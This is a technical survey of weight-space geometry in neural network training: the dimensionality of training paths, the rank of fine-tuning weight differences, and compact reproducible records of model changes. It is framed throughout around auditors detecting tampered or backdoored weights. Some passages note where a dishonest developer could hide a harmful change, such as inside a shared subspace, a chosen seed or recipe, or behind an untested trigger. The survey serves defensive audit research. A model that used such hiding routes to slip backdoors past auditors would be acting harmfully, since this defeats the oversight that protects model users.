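In *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyze training on bowl-shaped surfaces. They prove that if the gap between steep and flat directions is large enough, there is a range of step sizes for which steps in the steep directions raise the expected error and steps in the flat directions lower it.

*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) repeated the test with several machines that train separate copies of the model and periodically average them, and got the same result. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) left out the steep directions from the start of training. Accuracy often matched or beat that of ordinary training, but the runs frequently diverged at larger step sizes. *BSFA* (2025) rescaled the steep and flat parts of each step separately and found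 that the steep part mainly affects whether training is stable, while the flat part mainly affects how fast it goes.

So the useful movement happens outside the ten or so steepest directions, the ones the gradient most obviously points to. The training path might still stay within a few of the millions of other directions. Song and colleagues note that another team trained a small image classifier within 15 directions taken from the classifier's own training path. This doesn't conflict with Song and colleagues' result, because those 15 were not the steepest directions.

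In language models, even the gradient's main directions are mostly unstable. Some memory-saving training methods keep only the strongest singular directions of each matrix's gradient and recalculate them periodically, assuming they drift slowly. In *No Subspace to Track*, Thomas (2026) tested this assumption on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. He split one batch of text in half and calculated the top 128 directions from each half, with no training in between. The two sets differed by 73% of the maximum possible distance, about the same as two sets separated by a full interval of training (74%). Only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible.

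The strengths of the gradient directions fall off so smoothly after the first few that there is no natural cutoff, and a small change in the data reshuffles the directions near any cutoff chosen. More data doesn't fix this, because the weak directions contain real signal as well as noise. Thomas found the same pattern in models from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and it was stronger in larger models. If an auditor built a reference from the main gradient directions, another sample of text would produce a substantially different reference.

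### Directions that training leaves alone

In *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) instead studied how the final weights depend on the starting weights. Their network had 4,810 weights and classified small images of handwritten digits. They calculated how a tiny shift in each starting weight would change every final weight. These effects form a matrix, the *training Jacobian*, whose singular values are the factors by which training stretches or shrinks a shift in each direction.

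On a bowl-shaped surface with curvature h in some direction, training for a time t multiplies a shift in that direction by $e^{-ht}$. If the surface is flat in that direction, h is zero and the factor is exactly 1, because training never moves the weights along it. About 3,000 of the 4,810 singular values in the real network were extremely close to 1.

| What training does to a shift | Number of directions | Directions needed to train |
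|---|---|---|
| Enlarges it ("chaotic") | 500–750 | about 1,000 |
| Leaves it almost unchanged ("bulk") | about 3,000 | about 4,000 |
| Shrinks it ("stable") | 750–1,000 | about 300 |

The ranges combine two sets of sizes that Belrose and Scherlis give, and the regions have no sharp boundaries. For the last column, they trained the network within increasingly large sets of directions, starting with the clearest examples of each kind and adding directions from neighbouring regions when those ran out. Song and colleagues use "bulk" for all but the steepest few directions, and learning happens in that bulk, whereas Belrose and Scherlis use the word for the directions in which almost nothing happens.

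This result comes closest to a yes. Ordinary training changed the weights very little along most directions, and training confined to the remaining directions worked about as well as unrestricted training. But about 1,800 directions remained, equal to 38% of the number of weights. The same network could learn in about 300 well-chosen directions, far fewer than ordinary training used.

The unchanged directions overlapped far more than chance between runs from different random starts, and even between runs with true and shuffled labels. When Belrose and Scherlis trained on random noise instead of digits, the unchanged region almost disappeared. The input images therefore largely determine which directions training uses, and an auditor who knew the training data could in principle work out those directions without repeating the developer's exact run.

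Shifting the final weights in one of the unchanged directions had virtually no effect on predictions for ordinary digits. On images of random noise, it had about as much effect as a shift in any other direction. A large change in one of these directions would look suspicious to someone comparing the weights, since honest training rarely produces one, but it would not show up in a test on ordinary digits. This analysis is hard to apply to large models because the training Jacobian of a 7-billion-weight model would have 49 quintillion entries. Belrose and Scherlis can only suggest that approximations might help.

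### Why plots of training runs look low-dimensional

Researchers often record a network's weights at many points in training and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the recorded points vary most, then the direction in which they vary second most, and so on. The first two components usually account for most of the variance, and plotting the run along them gives a smooth curve. This can make training look nearly two-dimensional.

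Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that a path with no purpose at all gives a similar picture. They considered a random walk, in which every step goes in a fresh random direction. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the k-th component's share of the variance is

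$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The first component explains 61% of the variance, the second 15%, and the first twelve together 95%. Yet a walk of 1,000 steps in a high-dimensional space moves in 1,000 independent directions, because each step is almost at right angles to all the earlier ones. The variance is concentrated because each position is the sum of all the steps so far. Every position in the second half of the walk includes all the steps of the first half, so late positions differ from early ones in a consistent way, and the first component captures that difference. The curves are smooth for the same reason.

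They then compared this with ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. The variances generally matched those of a random walk, except for the first component. It was larger than the formula predicts, especially near the end of training, so the network drifted in a consistent direction for long stretches. Only that excess is evidence of structure, because a random walk would show the rest of the concentration anyway. The measurement therefore needs a comparison with chance, like Altaf's noise baseline for stable rank. Even real drift in one run gives an auditor no reason to expect the next run to drift the same way.

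### Similar predictions from different weights

The evidence for a common path is better when networks are compared by their predictions. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations, varying the design, size, optimiser, data processing and random start. They saved each network at about 70 points in training, which gave them 151,407 models. They described each model by the probabilities it gave to ten classes for each of 50,000 training images, so each model was a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. The distance between two models depended on how much these probabilities overlapped, averaged over the images.

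Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in these distances, and 50 captured 98%. On images the networks had not trained on, the figures were 63% and 95%. The models lay close to a *manifold*, a curved surface with few dimensions. Networks of different designs followed distinguishable paths along it, while the choice of optimiser affected the paths less and the random initialisation very little. Some similarity is inevitable, because most networks begin by giving every class about the same probability and end near the correct labels. But networks that had first memorised random labels started elsewhere, and their paths soon merged with the others.

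None of this implies that the weights follow a common path. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the network's weight matrices but leaves its predictions exactly the same. Mao and colleagues could include networks with 0.3 million and 44 million weights in one analysis because the analysis did not use the weights.

In a later paper, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, argue that the task causes the low dimension. The networks themselves are flexible enough to fit random labels, so a lack of flexibility can't be the reason. Very simple linear models, which only add up weighted pixel values, produce a similar manifold, and linear models are easy enough to analyse exactly. Gradient descent splits their error into independent components. After t steps of size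 α, component i has shrunk to

$$(1 - \alpha\lambda_i)^t$$

of its starting size, where λᵢ measures how strongly the i-th pattern of variation appears in the training inputs. In real images, text and sound these strengths fall off roughly exponentially. Suppose they start at 1 and each is about 37% of the one before. With α = 0.5, after 100 steps the first component of the error has gone, the fifth has shrunk by 60% and the tenth by only 0.6%. The predictions have hardly moved beyond the first few directions, however many weights the model has.

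In this analysis, longer training also raises the dimension because it brings in weaker components. Larger random starting weights, relative to the weights the model has to reach, spread the paths out. The shared manifold lets an auditor predict behaviour on the task's own data fairly well, but a backdoor might not show up on that data.

### One subspace for many models?

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim about weights. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, they hypothesise that networks of the same design converge on the same few directions in each layer, largely regardless of their task, data or random starting weights. They analysed over 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, 500 vision transformers that classify images, 177 GPT-2 models and 50 versions of LLaMA3-8B.

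The method stacks the corresponding weight matrices from all the models, subtracts an average, and uses singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the remaining variance. It can analyze the rows, the columns or both. Each model is then represented as the average plus its own combination of the shared directions. For the Mistral adapters, 16 or fewer directions per layer held most of the information. Adapters rebuilt from the shared directions performed well even on tasks left out of the analysis, while those rebuilt from the leftover directions did much worse.

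Rebuilding the vision transformers' weights from 16 shared directions lowered average accuracy from 94.4% to 94.1% on models in the collection, and from 91.3% to 87.8% on five models outside it. Kaushik and colleagues left out the first and last layers, which vary from task to task.

The paper also contains a theorem about estimating the top k directions. If tasks come at random from some population, then with enough tasks and accurate enough training on each, the estimated directions approach the true ones. The error bound falls with the square root of the number of tasks and is divided by the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th eigenvalues, so it is useless when there is hardly any gap, as with the gradients that Thomas measured. The theorem is easy to misread as a proof of the hypothesis, but Kaushik and colleagues state that it "concerns estimation only". It does not show that a few directions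 are enough, and it applies to the functions that networks compute, which match their weights only under idealised conditions.

The evidence therefore has to come from the models, and many of them are related. The LLaMA models are fine-tunes, and every Mistral adapter modifies the same base. Fine-tunes of one base resemble each other, whatever training did afterwards, because most of their weights come from the base. Subtracting the average may not remove this similarity. When the method analyses only the rows or only the columns, it subtracts a single average for each row or column position, which leaves most of a shared base matrix in place. When it analyses both, it subtracts the entire average matrix but adds it back when rebuilding each model. High accuracy after rebuilding could therefore come largely from the base. A useful control would be to rebuild the models from the average alone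 and measure their accuracy.

Little criticism has been published. *Position* (2026), a paper on generating network weights with AI, calls the evidence "still preliminary". The most direct objections are anonymous comments on the forum Hacker News, where lukeplato (2025) posted a link to Kaushik and colleagues' paper. One commenter claimed that the 500 vision transformers are all fine-tunes of one base model, although the paper describes them as having varied initialisations. Another pointed out that reordering a network's neurons changes its principal directions without changing what it does, so independently trained networks have no reason to share exact directions. A third asked whether random weights would produce the same pattern.

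Networks trained from scratch offer a fairer test because they have no common ancestor. Kaushik and colleagues analysed nine independently trained ResNet-50 classifiers. When they rebuilt networks from a shared subspace, average accuracy on tasks outside the analysis was 77.9%, compared with 81.0% for the originals. This is their strongest evidence that common ancestry doesn't fully explain the shared subspace. But nine is a small sample, and the collection scored low on their own measure of suitability for the method. The networks were also convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across an image, and such filters tend to become similar edge detectors whatever the task. Kaushik and colleagues list this tendency among the likely causes, but it would not give independently trained language models a common subspace.

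### A reference for normal changes

It would be enough for an auditor if honest fine-tunes of one base model changed its weights in a shared set of directions, even if those directions weren't universal. The auditor could learn the directions from trusted examples, split a new weight difference into the parts inside and outside the subspace they span, and investigate any model with an unusually large part outside. Khilar's backdoor auditor already uses a handful of harmless fine-tunes for a similar purpose.

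For this purpose the subspace has to describe weight differences, with the base model subtracted exactly. It also has to contain honest changes the auditor has not seen before, which may vary a lot. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) trained one base model with several methods and compared the ten strongest output directions of the resulting weight differences. The main directions from supervised fine-tuning and from methods that weight examples by reward were within about 10 degrees of each other. Direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference tuning, produced directions at almost exactly 90 degrees to those of supervised fine-tuning. A reference subspace built from supervised fine-tunes would therefore flag an honest preference-tuned model as abnormal.

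*Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that the alignment between models with a common base varied with how much data their developers used for further training and with the training method. An auditor might need a separate reference for each kind of training, and would have to know which one applies or trust the developer to say.

Kaushik and colleagues removed everything outside the shared subspace from models and tested whether they still performed their tasks. An auditor needs to know how large the removed part is in honest models, and whether it is reliably larger in tampered ones. The 3.5-point drop for the five outside vision transformers suggests that the removed part contains something useful even in honest models. A subspace large enough to avoid such losses would produce fewer false alarms, but it would also give a dishonest developer more room to make a harmful change inside it.

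## Is the weight difference left by fine-tuning low-rank?

Researchers who measured the rank of real weight differences have reported values above 99% of the maximum. When Hu and colleagues designed LoRA, they supposed that full fine-tuning changes each weight matrix in only a few directions, which would give an auditor a short list of directions to examine. Both descriptions can fit the same matrix, because rank can be measured in several ways and rounding distorts some of them.

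### Few changed weights, nearly full rank

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares published models from before and after reinforcement learning, a term it uses to include preference tuning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, although the developers had left every weight free to change. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were in nearly every matrix of the network. In the four models whose ranks the paper reports, the matrices of weight differences averaged 99.2–99.8% of full rank.

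A weight difference that is mostly zeros can easily have full rank. Suppose training changes only the 4,096 diagonal entries of a 4096 × 4096 matrix, which are 0.02% of the total. Each row of the difference then has its one non-zero number in a different column, so no row is a combination of the others and the rank is full. If training changes a random 5% of the entries instead, each row has about 205 changes in its own pattern, and the rank is almost certainly full. Since a rank-1 change can also alter every entry, an auditor can't infer the rank from the number of changed weights, or infer that number from the rank.

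Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the unchanged weights mainly to the text used for training. Reinforcement learning mostly trains on answers that the model already finds probable, so it has less to change. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers sampled from the model itself left 91% of the weights unchanged, while preference tuning on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged.

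### What rounding does to a weight difference

Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight of 0.02 keeps its stored value until the change exceeds about 0.00006. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate near 0.000001, and with the usual optimisers a weight moves by roughly that much per step. Changing the stored value would therefore take about sixty steps in the same direction. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) calls this effect "weight sticking".

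Training software often keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small updates add up until they are large enough to change the 16-bit weights. Without this copy, the small updates are lost. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), more than 99.4% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same from one step to the next even with a 32-bit copy.

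Rounding can also turn a low-rank change into a sparse, full-rank one. Take a matrix whose entries keep only two significant figures, and add 0.2 to each of them, which is a rank-1 change:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 10 & 1.0 \\ 1.0 & 10 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 10.2 & 1.2 \\ 1.2 & 10.2 \end{bmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{bmatrix} 10 & 1.2 \\ 1.2 & 10 \end{bmatrix}$$

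The tens round back to where they started. Half of the stored difference is now zero, and its rank is 2.

The measured share of unchanged weights also depends on how one tests for a change. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For very small weights, that is wider than the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values, so the test misses some real changes. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a test equivalent to comparing the stored bits. On a partly newer set of models, it found 36–92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6–19% after supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate made more changes large enough to alter the stored values, and most of the sparsity disappeared.

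But rounding doesn't fully explain which weights change. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same base model but used different data and methods. When they compared the runs in pairs, 55–60% of the weights that either run changed in one block of the network were changed by both, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. They then rearranged some layers of another model without changing its output. In those layers, the overlap between a run on the rearranged model and an ordinary run fell to chance. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained weights steers where reinforcement learning makes its larger changes, and that rounding hides the smaller ones.

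Rounding errors also inflate the rank, because they add a faint, noise-like matrix to the difference. Altaf simulated these errors for published models. In the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, 52% of the stored weights were identical before and after, and only 3% of the directions in the difference were stronger than rounding alone could produce. For the preference-tuning stage, the figures were 39% and 13%. In Altaf's own first training runs, which stored weights in bfloat16, 77–98% of the weights never changed. When Altaf repeated the runs with 32-bit weights, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same, so rank can be measured in these runs with almost no interference from rounding.

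### Five measures of rank

Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of a weight difference. The *energy* of a direction is its squared singular value, and its share of the total is

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

One of the measures below uses shares of the singular values themselves, $q_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$. Altaf fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, on 10,000 instructions with answers, and calculated five measures of rank for each of 168 matrices. The noise baseline is the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. All values except those in the last row are averages, given as fractions of the highest possible rank:

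| Measure | Definition | Fine-tuning | Noise | Base weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σᵢ that are at least 0.01σ₁ | 0.973 | 0.996 | 0.976 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ) | 0.816 | 0.928 | 0.846 |
| 90% energy rank | smallest k for which p₁ + … + pₖ ≥ 0.9 | 0.541 | 0.716 | 0.590 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 0.381 | 0.754 | 0.537 |
| Stable rank | 1 / p₁ | 0.097 | 0.436 | 0.178 |
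| Energy in the top direction | p₁ | 4.2% | 0.6% | 2.2% |

The measures differ in how much weight they give to the strongest directions. The threshold count counts a direction with 1% of the top direction's strength the same as the top direction, while stable rank depends only on the top direction's share. For the earlier two-by-two difference, whose singular values are √45 and √5, the five measures are 2, 1.75, 1, 1.22 and 1.11.

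The threshold count barely separates fine-tuning from noise. It puts fine-tuning at 97% of full rank, only 2% below noise, when it includes every direction with at least 1% of the top direction's strength. That cutoff is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. With a 10% cutoff, fine-tuning drops to 78.7% of full rank, against 96.4% for noise. Stable rank shows a much larger gap, with fine-tuning 78% below noise. The top direction holds about seven times as much energy as it would in a random matrix, yet reaching 90% of the energy takes more than half of all the directions. In a matrix with 896 directions, that is about 485, far more than the 8 of a typical LoRA adapter.

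The weight difference has a few strong directions and many weak ones. Altaf found the same pattern in thirteen pairs of published models with up to 8 billion weights. The weight differences between the paired models had threshold counts of 91–99% of the maximum, and their stable ranks were 1.6 to 27 times lower than those of noise.

### The same shape from different lessons

Altaf tested whether an auditor can infer from a concentrated difference that a model was taught something specific, such as following instructions. He trained the same base models on other material, with the same settings and about the same amount of text. The three controls used Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the words in random order. SmolLM2-360M, another small open model, went through the same supervised runs.

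| Training material | Stable rank, Qwen | Top direction, Qwen | Stable rank, SmolLM2 | Top direction, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and answers | 0.097 | 4.2% | 0.025 | 8.3% |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 4.0% | 0.020 | 9.6% |
| Python code | 0.094 | 3.8% | 0.034 | 5.5% |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 0.042 | 9.0% | 0.009 | 21.0% |
| Preferences | 0.053 | 5.8% | – | – |
| Preferences, half swapped | 0.055 | 5.7% | – | – |
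| Noise | 0.436 | 0.6% | 0.354 | 0.5% |

The stable rank for instruction training is not unusual. On Qwen it is almost the same as for Wikipedia and code, and on SmolLM2 it falls between them. The scrambled text produced the most concentrated difference, although a model can learn little from it beyond how common each word is. Altaf has no explanation for this. An auditor who took concentration as a sign of a narrow, deliberate change would have picked out the scrambled-text run, the least meaningful in the set.

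The preference runs started from the Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions. For the control, Altaf swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of the pairs, so that the data expressed no consistent preference. On new pairs, the model trained on unswapped data favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the control 51%, which is about chance. The two weight differences had the same size and almost the same stable rank. Their main directions were about as similar as those of two runs on unswapped data with different random seeds. However, both runs saw the same prompts and answers, and this one small model learned its preferences only weakly, so stronger preference learning might make the two weight differences easier to tell apart.

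In the supervised runs, the directions held more information about the training data than the shape did. Altaf measured the overlap between the 16 strongest output directions of two weight differences, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and random ones score 0.02–0.04. On SmolLM2, pairs of runs on the same kind of data scored 0.34–0.51, while pairs on different kinds (instructions, Wikipedia and code) scored 0.12–0.13.

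Another experiment shows that an update's singular values alone don't determine its effect on the model. Altaf took the difference between the base and instruction-following versions of Qwen3-0.6B, kept its singular values and replaced its directions with random ones. Adding the result to the base model cut its accuracy on GSM8K, the school-level math problems, from 59.5% to 5.8%. Adding the real difference, which has the same singular values, gives the instruction-following version, which scores 64.5%. All five measures of rank use only the singular values, so they are the same for the useful update and the harmful one.

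### LoRA makes a different kind of change

A LoRA adapter has no long tail of weak directions, because its rank is limited from the start. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found that the two methods change the weights differently even when they do equally well on the task. Auditors therefore can't assume that an adapter is a simplified version of the full update that keeps only its strong directions.

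They compared the singular directions of the whole weight matrix before and after training, rather than those of the difference. Let xᵢ be the singular directions of the base matrix. A singular direction y of the new matrix is an *intruder dimension* if it resembles none of them:

$$\max_i \cos(y, x_i) < \varepsilon$$

Here ε is a similarity threshold. A direction can be unlike every base direction even though the base directions together span the whole space. For example, a direction spread evenly over 4,096 of them has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each.

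In LLaMA2-7B, intruders appeared among the ten strongest directions of matrices trained with LoRA at ranks up to 256. Full fine-tuning produced almost none and mostly made small adjustments to existing directions. In one comparison, the intruders disappeared at rank 2,048, where an adapter has about as much freedom as full fine-tuning.

The intruders contributed little to the new skill. Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix of a LLaMA2-7B model, trained on mathematics with a rank-256 adapter, to 30% of its size. Accuracy on mathematics fell by 0.1%, while forgetting, meaning the damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text, fell by a third. LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but it caused more at high learning rates, where it produced many intruders. An auditor who looked only at the strongest new directions in these models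 would learn more about side effects than about what the developer meant to teach.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can also change different parts of a network. Kazakov, Javat and Cakir (2026), in *How Does SAM-3 Adapt?*, fine-tuned a model that outlines objects in images. On scans of colon tumours, the two methods scored almost the same for overlap with the correct outline (0.865 for LoRA and 0.860 for full fine-tuning, up from 0.790). In the attention matrices they analysed, 95% of the energy of the weight change from full fine-tuning was in the part that draws the outline, while 98% of the energy of LoRA's change was in the part that processes the image. Requiring developers to use adapters such as LoRA would therefore not just make the same change more compact.

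### Do the strong directions reproduce the behaviour?

The direct way to test whether the tail matters is to remove it and run the model, as Kazakov and colleagues did with a fully fine-tuned SAM-3. In the matrices they studied, a few directions held most of the energy, a larger share than in Altaf's language models. When they rebuilt those matrices from the strongest directions alone, the results improved as they added directions but stayed below those of the original fine-tuned model.

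Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, tested both parts of the difference separately. They preference-tuned a language model with rank-64 LoRA adapters, then split each matrix's change into a *head*, made of the 16 strongest directions, and a *tail*, made of the other 48. One run favoured tasks with short, direct solutions and another favoured tasks that need several steps. The test tasks were similar to the training tasks, unfamiliar, or designed to catch shortcuts. These are the percentages of correct answers:

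| Run and test | Base | Whole adapter | Head only | Tail only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, similar tasks | 16.1 | 22.6 | 0.7 | 15.7 |
| Direct, unfamiliar tasks | 8.6 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 8.9 |
| Direct, trap tasks | 32.9 | 50.6 | 21.2 | 31.9 |
| Multi-step, similar tasks | 16.1 | 21.0 | 2.6 | 15.9 |
| Multi-step, unfamiliar tasks | 8.6 | 1.3 | 17.5 | 8.3 |
| Multi-step, trap tasks | 32.9 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 29.9 |

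The head alone reproduced the whole adapter's score on only one of the six tests. On similar tasks, it nearly wiped out the model's ability, which the whole adapter had improved. So the tail matters, even though the model behaved almost like the base model with the tail alone. The effects of the two parts don't simply add up, because each layer passes its altered output to the next.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the head from one run with the tail from the other. Both combinations behaved much like the head alone and unlike either complete adapter, so a tail apparently works only with the head it was trained with. Restricting training to the 16 strongest directions at every step didn't recover the full result either. These experiments all used adapters, so they don't show how the much longer tail of a full fine-tuning update behaves.

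In reinforcement learning, a single direction in each weight matrix sometimes seems to be enough. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang et al., 2026) builds on an earlier finding that the strongest direction retains nearly all the improvement in reasoning, provided it is scaled up to have as much energy as the entire original difference. The required factor is the square root of the stable rank, so a stable rank of 100 means making the direction ten times as strong. Ye and colleagues note that the direction would otherwise be too weak to have an effect. They also tried keeping only the strongest direction every ten steps during training. Accuracy on new number puzzles stayed close to that of ordinary training, but scores on a safety test fell.

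They then tested five finished models on instruction following, general knowledge and safety. In the four models trained only with reinforcement learning, keeping just the enlarged top direction lowered 15 of 16 scores by 2.6 to 7.2 points. The fifth model had also undergone supervised fine-tuning, and its safety score rose from 45% to 66%. Ye and colleagues conclude that in reinforcement learning the tail preserves abilities other than reasoning. But their edit both removes the tail and magnifies the top direction, and the magnification could account for some of the losses.

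The effect of deleting an update's weakest directions depends on how much is deleted. Altaf deleted the weakest 17% of directions from the Qwen3-0.6B update. These held 1.1% of the update's energy, and accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems did not measurably change. Deleting weak directions that together held 59% of the energy lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. The smaller deletion shows only that those directions weren't needed for school mathematics.

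For an auditor, the main risk in discarding the tail is that singular values don't reflect which inputs a matrix receives. A direction with a tenth of the top singular value holds a hundredth as much energy. But if an unusual prompt produces an input ten times as strong along that direction as along the top one, the two directions change the matrix's output equally. To rule this out, an auditor would need to know which inputs the model will receive. Running the model with the tail alone is not a sufficient check. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the tail did almost nothing by itself, yet the model behaved very differently without it.

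## How short can a complete record of a change be?

Discarding the weak directions of a weight difference can change how the model behaves, so an auditor who wants the whole change needs a complete record. This is a file from which anyone with the base model can rebuild the new weights bit for bit. Its length depends mostly on how the developer trained the model. A developer who restricts training from the start may need only a few dozen bytes. After ordinary full fine-tuning, a complete record usually takes gigabytes, and the shorter records that people use in practice describe a slightly different model.

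### A seed and thirteen numbers

Morris and colleagues used TinyLoRA to make a model better at mathematics by training 13 numbers. A complete record of that change would contain only a digest of the base model, a recipe, a random seed and the 13 numbers. The recipe is a public program that fixes which matrices change and how to compute and round each change. The seed is the starting value for a pseudorandom number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same seed, so nobody has to store the random matrices it generates.

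To check a published model, a verifier first confirms that their copy of the base model has the right digest. They then run the recipe, which regenerates the random matrices, combines them using the 13 numbers and adds the result to the base weights. If the rebuilt model has the same digest as the published one, the record accounts for every difference between the base model and the published one.

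At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take 208 bits, or 26 bytes. The model's 7.6 billion weights take about 15.2 gigabytes at the same precision, nearly 600 million times as much. Even the digest of the base model, typically 256 bits, takes more space than the 13 numbers.

These figures leave out whatever the verifier already has. Zhu and colleagues used TinyLoRA to derive guarantees about accuracy, and they state exactly what they count for a 4-billion-weight model. They leave out the base weights, the 249 places where the model changes, the singular directions and the seed (42), because these are the same for every model the recipe can produce. They count the 3,984 trained numbers, each rounded to one of five values, and the list of those values. The total is 3,426 to 7,987 bits depending on the task, which is less than a kilobyte.

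A developer who can choose the recipe after training could hide almost anything in it, because the recipe is a program and can contain the new weights. Choosing the seed after training is a milder version of the same problem. Someone who tries a million seeds and keeps the most convenient one adds about 20 bits of information that aren't included in the record's length. So someone else should choose the recipe and seed, or the developer should have to publish them before training.

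A short record proves only that the change is at most that complex. No general method can find the shortest description of a file, so failing to find a short record doesn't show that the change is complicated.

### How many models fit in a record

A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, so a recipe with one adjustable number can produce at most 65,536 models. A single machine could test them all in about 46 days at one minute per model. Training one number can still be useful. Morris and colleagues gained about 4 percentage points on school mathematics that way.

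With 208 bits there are about 4 × 10⁶² possible models, and testing a billion of them per second would take around 10⁴⁶ years. If each of the 13 numbers could take only five values, there would be 1.2 billion models. Testing those at one minute each would take about 2,300 machine-years, which a large data centre could manage, but the model might not train well with numbers that coarse.

Testing every model in a family also requires knowing what to test for. If a backdoor responds only to a phrase that the auditor never tries, the auditor will miss it even after testing all 65,536 models.

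### When honest machines disagree

Comparing digests fails if even one bit differs, and different computers often get different last few bits for the same calculation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums among many units, and the order of addition can vary with the chip and the software.

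Two honest verifiers with different software could also rebuild substantially different models from the same 13 TinyLoRA numbers. TinyLoRA's recipe begins with a singular value decomposition of every matrix, which doesn't determine the signs of the singular directions. A program can flip an input direction and its matching output direction together and still get a correct decomposition of the base matrix. But TinyLoRA's change also includes terms that combine directions from different pairs, and flipping one of the pairs reverses the sign of those terms.

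The recipe can prevent this by specifying the signs, the software and the order of the arithmetic. The developer could also publish the singular directions. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, the two strongest input and output directions take about 33 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. Including them for the whole model would add several megabytes, so the record would no longer be tiny, but it would depend much less on the verifier's software.

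### Fine-tuning every weight with a short record

TinyLoRA gets its short record by allowing only a few kinds of change. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, found a way to change every weight and still keep the record short. Their method, MeZO, doesn't calculate a gradient. At each step it uses a seed to generate a random change z to all the weights, then measures the model's error L on some examples after moving a small distance ε along z and after moving the same distance the other way:

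$$g = \frac{L(\theta + \varepsilon z) - L(\theta - \varepsilon z)}{2\varepsilon}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g\, z$$

If moving along z raises the error, g is positive and the update goes the other way. The step size η comes from the recipe, and one master seed generates the seeds for all the steps, so the only new information in each step is the number g. A run of 20,000 steps on a 66-billion-weight model produces 20,000 two-byte numbers, or 40 kilobytes. Malladi and colleagues report that a LoRA adapter for the same model takes 38 megabytes.

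A verifier can rebuild the model by repeating the updates, without the training data and without running the model. A verifier who had the data could also spot-check individual steps, since each value of g takes only two measurements of the error. These checks would provide evidence about how the developer trained the model as well as about the resulting weights.

On a 13-billion-weight model, the best version of MeZO came within 1% of full fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. On CommitmentBank, a language-understanding test, it scored only 69.6%, compared with 83.9% for full fine-tuning. MeZO also took 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for ordinary training, although each of its steps is much faster. Each task had 1,000 training examples, so these results are weak evidence about whether MeZO could replace the much longer training that developers use for general-purpose models.

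Long runs take a while to replay. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Full-Parameter Tuning of Billion-Sized Language Models*, considered 50 participants who each contribute 200 steps in each of 30 rounds. Replaying all 300,000 steps on a 3-billion-weight model would take over 5 hours on a data-centre graphics processor and over 60 hours on a laptop chip. Their method, FedKSeed, instead reuses a fixed list of K seeds and adds up all the values of g that belong to each one:

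$$\theta = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{K} a_j z_j$$

Here aⱼ is the total for seed j. Rebuilding the model takes K updates however long training lasts, and each round requires less than 18 kilobytes of communication. The formula describes a random slice with K adjustable numbers, like the ones Li, Farkhoor and colleagues used to measure intrinsic dimension. Every machine must use the same random number generator. Replaying the steps one by one may also produce weights that differ in their last bits from those computed using the totals, so the recipe has to specify which procedure defines the model.

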